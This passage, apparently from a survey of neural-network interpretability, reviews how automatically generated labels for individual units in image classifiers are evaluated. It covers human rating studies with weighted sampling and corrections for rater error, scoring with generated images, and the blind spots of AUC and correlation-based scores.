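The Network Dissection rating study described earlier has this design, with 15 highlighted images per unit. The results for all five convolutional layers of AlexNet were:

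| Layer | Units in the test | Human-written phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The comparison favours the human phrases, because a unit entered the test only if a first group of raters had agreed with its human phrase. A second group then judged the same phrase, so the 91% at conv5 mainly measures how well the two groups agree. Bau and colleagues call it "human consistency". If Network Dissection found a good label for a unit that people had failed to describe, that label did not count.

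The study confirms that most conv5 labels in the test describe what the unit responds to most strongly, but it can't confirm that a label has the right scope. For one conv4 unit, Network Dissection's label was "crosswalk" and the human phrase was "horizontal lines". If the unit's top patches show crosswalks, raters would accept both. To choose between them, raters would need images with horizontal lines but no crosswalk, such as window blinds, and they would see such images only if the unit responded strongly to them.

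*CoSy* makes a similar objection to studies in which people describe a unit's top images and researchers compare the descriptions with automatic labels. These studies test labels only against the unit's strongest activations, which may not represent its overall behaviour. In the evaluation of FALCON, another labelling method, participants saw both strongly and weakly activating images and chose which of several explanations fitted best. This gives better evidence about scope, but it only ranks the explanations, so participants may choose a bad label because the others are worse.

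### Raters who see a weighted sample

In *Beyond Top Activations*, raters judge images from a unit's whole range of activations, and the score is the correlation between the activations and the raters' labels. Labelling all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would cost about $600 for one unit-label pair, so the raters see only a sample. A uniform sample doesn't work for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, a sample of 180 images has about a five in six chance of containing no example of it.

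The solution is to sample the images that matter most to the correlation. Image i contributes the product uᵢvᵢ, where uᵢ is its activation and vᵢ its label, each with the mean subtracted. The sampling error is smallest if the chance of drawing image i is proportional to the size of its contribution:

q*(i) ∝ |uᵢvᵢ|

The true labels are unknown before the study, so estimates from SigLIP, the image-and-text model, stand in for them. The sampling also includes a uniform part, in case SigLIP is wrong:

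q(i) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(i) + 0.2 × 1/n

Each drawn image is then weighted by (1/n)/q(i), so images that were more likely to be drawn count for less. The uniform part of q keeps every weight at or below 5. Without it, an image that SigLIP wrongly scored low could get a very large weight and badly distort the estimate.

The *Beyond Top Activations* abstract reports that this reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per unit, SigLIP detected the concept almost perfectly (an AUC of at least 0.99) for about half of the units, and the average error in the correlation for those units fell from 68% to 9%. For units where SigLIP was close to chance, the error stayed at 27%.

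### Correcting rater errors

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that they answered wrongly about 23% of the time. This error rate severely distorts scores for rare concepts. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show the concept and one rater with this error rate labels them all. The rater would wrongly say yes to about 11,500 images, and a unit that detected the concept perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.04 with the rater's answers. Taking the majority vote of three raters would raise the correlation to 0.07.

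The study instead uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each image shows the concept. If k of m raters say yes, the error rate is η and the prior probability is β, then

P(concept) = β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − β)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ].

With three raters and a prior of 5%, three yes answers give a probability of 66%, two give 15%, and one gives 1.5%. A majority vote would treat the label as certain after two yes answers. The prior can also come from SigLIP. If SigLIP's estimate for an image is 50%, two yes answers out of three give 77%.

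In a validation test, nine raters labelled 600 images for each of ten ResNet-50 units, and ImageNet's labels served as the ground truth. Together, the sampling and the correction reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling and majority voting at about 1/40 of the cost.

The main study used 180 images and three raters, which cost $2.16 per pair. At those settings, the expected error in a single correlation is still about 20% with the SigLIP prior and 25% with the fixed prior. Agreement between the raters was also low, at 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 on the validation units. Some of the disagreement comes from the labels, since one method occasionally returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything visible in an image.

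### Which explanations did best

The study compared five methods on 100 units from a late layer of each network, at a total cost of $2,160. Two of the methods, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, were described earlier. Linear Explanations is Oikarinen and Weng's method, limited here to one concept per unit. DnD and MAIA use large language models to write descriptions. The table gives average correlations for three sources of labels: SigLIP alone, raters with a SigLIP prior, and raters with the fixed 5% prior.

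| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, raters and SigLIP | ResNet-50, raters | ViT, SigLIP | ViT, raters and SigLIP | ViT, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| DnD | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
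| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column, but its lead depends heavily on SigLIP. Its advantage over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant for both networks with the SigLIP prior but for neither with the fixed prior, where the difference for ViT could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its labels, so if SigLIP is wrong about a concept, the same mistake can affect both the label and the evaluation. Linear Explanations still ranked first when the prior came from SigLIP 2 instead, but SigLIP 2 is from the same model family and may well share some of SigLIP's mistakes. The columns without a SigLIP prior are more independent evidence, although SigLIP still guided the choice of images there.

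The lower rankings are less settled. MAIA ranks third on ViT with the SigLIP prior and last without it. In the 2025 version of *Beyond Top Activations*, which used 90 images and two raters, MAIA ranked third on ViT without the prior.

Linear Explanations also benefits from the choice of score. It is the only one of the five methods optimised to explain the full range of activations, which the *Beyond Top Activations* project page gives as the likely reason for its success. The page also says that the language-model methods focus on the highest activations and produce labels that are too specific. Those labels might score higher with raters who see only top images.

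In a separate check, the researchers took each class in three other datasets, found the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest in meaning to the class name, and measured how well that unit detected the class. This check used neither raters nor correlation.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (AUC) | CIFAR-100 (AUC) | Places365 (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
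| INVERT | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| DnD | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations is first again, though it practically ties with CLIP-Dissect on Places365. INVERT beats CLIP-Dissect on CIFAR-100 but comes last on Places365.

None of the methods does well in absolute terms. Their average correlations in the rating study are below 0.25, although several ViT units had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one unit that seems to respond only to mountain goats.

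### Labels from a model

SigLIP can label every image without any raters. On the ten validation units, its labels alone were about as accurate as a SigLIP prior combined with 100 ratings per pair, or as 800 ratings without SigLIP. The researchers therefore recommend using SigLIP alone when the budget is small, and raters alone when collecting more than about 1,000 ratings per pair.

That advice probably applies best to concepts with ordinary names. The validation used ImageNet classes chosen for their relatively clear labels, which should be easy for SigLIP. A phrase like "vibrant green elements in nature" is harder to check, because even people may disagree about which photographs it fits.

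Model-made labels are especially convenient for logical formulas, since raters would have to label every concept in the formula. If SigLIP gives probabilities s and t for two concepts, the predicted activation is st for "s AND t" and 1 − (1 − s)(1 − t) for "s OR t". A photograph with probabilities of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat" gets 0.8 for "dog OR cat". Both calculations assume the concepts are independent, which is doubtful for concepts that usually appear together, such as "bed" and "pillow".

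Formulas look less good when scored by correlation than by IoU, which the search maximises. With SigLIP's labels, *Beyond Top Activations* reports an average correlation of 0.140 for Mu and Andreas's formulas on ResNet-50 and 0.124 for Network Dissection's single labels. INVERT's three-concept formulas raised the correlation from 0.187 to 0.234 on ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.134 to 0.110 on ViT. A formula can therefore raise the score its search optimises and still predict the unit's activations less well.

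### Images generated from the label

*CoSy* uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures from a prompt containing the label, so existing images don't need to be labeled. The network processes these pictures along with control images, usually a balanced selection from a validation set. *CoSy* then averages the unit's activation map to one number per image and compares the two groups using AUC and the mean activation difference.

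Scoring with generated images works only if the network responds to them as it does to real ones. Kopf and colleagues tried five prompts and two generators on 50 ImageNet classes, and found that Stable Diffusion XL with the most detailed prompt produced the images most similar to real photographs. They also found that, in four classifiers, the generated images activated output units slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the two distributions of activations overlapped heavily.

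They then checked that correct labels score higher than random ones. For ResNet-18's output units, the average AUC was 0.98 for the true class and 0.47 for a randomly chosen class. This suggests that the score can detect completely wrong labels, but labels that are slightly too narrow or too broad are much harder to detect.

The main weakness of scoring with generated images is that nobody marks which control images contain the concept, so all of them count as images without it. For example, the ImageNet validation set has 50 beagles among its 50,000 images. If we test a perfect beagle unit on these images plus 50 generated beagles, the top 100 images are all beagles, but the 50 from ImageNet count as errors. Precision and IoU are both 0.5. With 500 generated beagles, both would rise to 0.91 for the same unit and label. AUC is 0.9995 in both cases.

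A few unmarked examples hardly affect AUC or the mean activation difference, so both scores suit this design but failed the missing-labels test.

### Labels that are too narrow

The earlier unit responds equally to 20 breeds of dog and to nothing else, and the 50,000 control images include 50 photographs of each breed. Generated beagles activate the unit as much as any other dog, so on average they rank above the 49,000 images without dogs and half of the 1,000 with them. Their AUC is 49,500/50,000, or 0.99. Generated images of assorted dogs get the same AUC and the same mean activation difference, so "dog" loses the small advantage in AUC (1 against 0.99) that it had with true labels on every photograph.

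A label that is too broad lowers the score. If only one in ten generated animals is a dog of these breeds, the AUC for "animal" is about 0.54. But a generator that drew mostly dogs when prompted for an animal would hide the mistake.

Common concepts have a different problem. For a unit that is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, generated images of the concept tie with every control image that contains it. If the concept appears in a share p of the control images, and a tie counts as half a win, the scores for a correct label are

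AUC = 1 − p/2

MAD = √((1 − p)/p).

| Share of control images with the concept | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 31.6 |
| 2% | 0.99 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Both scores depend on how common a concept is when the control images are unmarked, but not when the labels are complete. Without marks, a perfect unit for a common colour can score far below a mediocre unit for a rare object. This might partly explain why *CoSy* finds explanations less accurate in lower layers, where units often respond to colours and textures that many photographs contain. The explanations may also actually be worse there, as the ratings of Network Dissection's labels suggest.

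Some 2026 work still relies on this pair of scores. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to refine a unit's label over several rounds, describes AUC and the mean activation difference as capturing different aspects of a unit's behaviour. But neither score can detect a label that is too narrow, such as "beagle" for a unit that responds to dogs in general. LINE also generates images of candidate concepts while searching for a label, so its labels may score higher because of quirks that these images share with the generated images used for scoring. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports correlation alongside AUC. This is a better safeguard because correlation falls when a label is too narrow.

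### Combining raters and generated images

Another remedy is to get recall from generated images and precision from raters. Recall, which some evaluations call an activation rate, is the share of generated images that activate the unit above its cutoff. Recall alone can't distinguish "beagle" from "dog" either. For precision, raters judge a random sample of all the photographs above the cutoff, since the top 15 may be unrepresentative. Precision and recall together are enough to calculate IoU.

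For the dog unit, with a cutoff that makes it active on the 1,000 dogs, the results would be:

| Label | Recall, from generated images | Precision, from raters | IoU | AUC, from generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Animal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

The combined score clearly picks "dog", and nobody has to label the 49,000 photographs that don't activate the unit. Rater errors need correcting here too. At an error rate of 23%, raters would say yes to "beagle" for about 26% of the active photographs, although only 5% show a beagle. Subtracting the error rate η from the share of yes answers and dividing the result by 1 − 2η recovers the true share on average.

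The recall estimate is harder to correct. Generated images tend to show a typical lamp in clear view, while photographs include lamps that are half hidden or far away. A unit that misses those lamps would have lower recall on photographs than on generated images, so an IoU calculated with the recall from generated images would be too high. Replacing recall with AUC would remove the need for a cutoff, but that combination almost never identified the correct label in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests with SigLIP's estimates.
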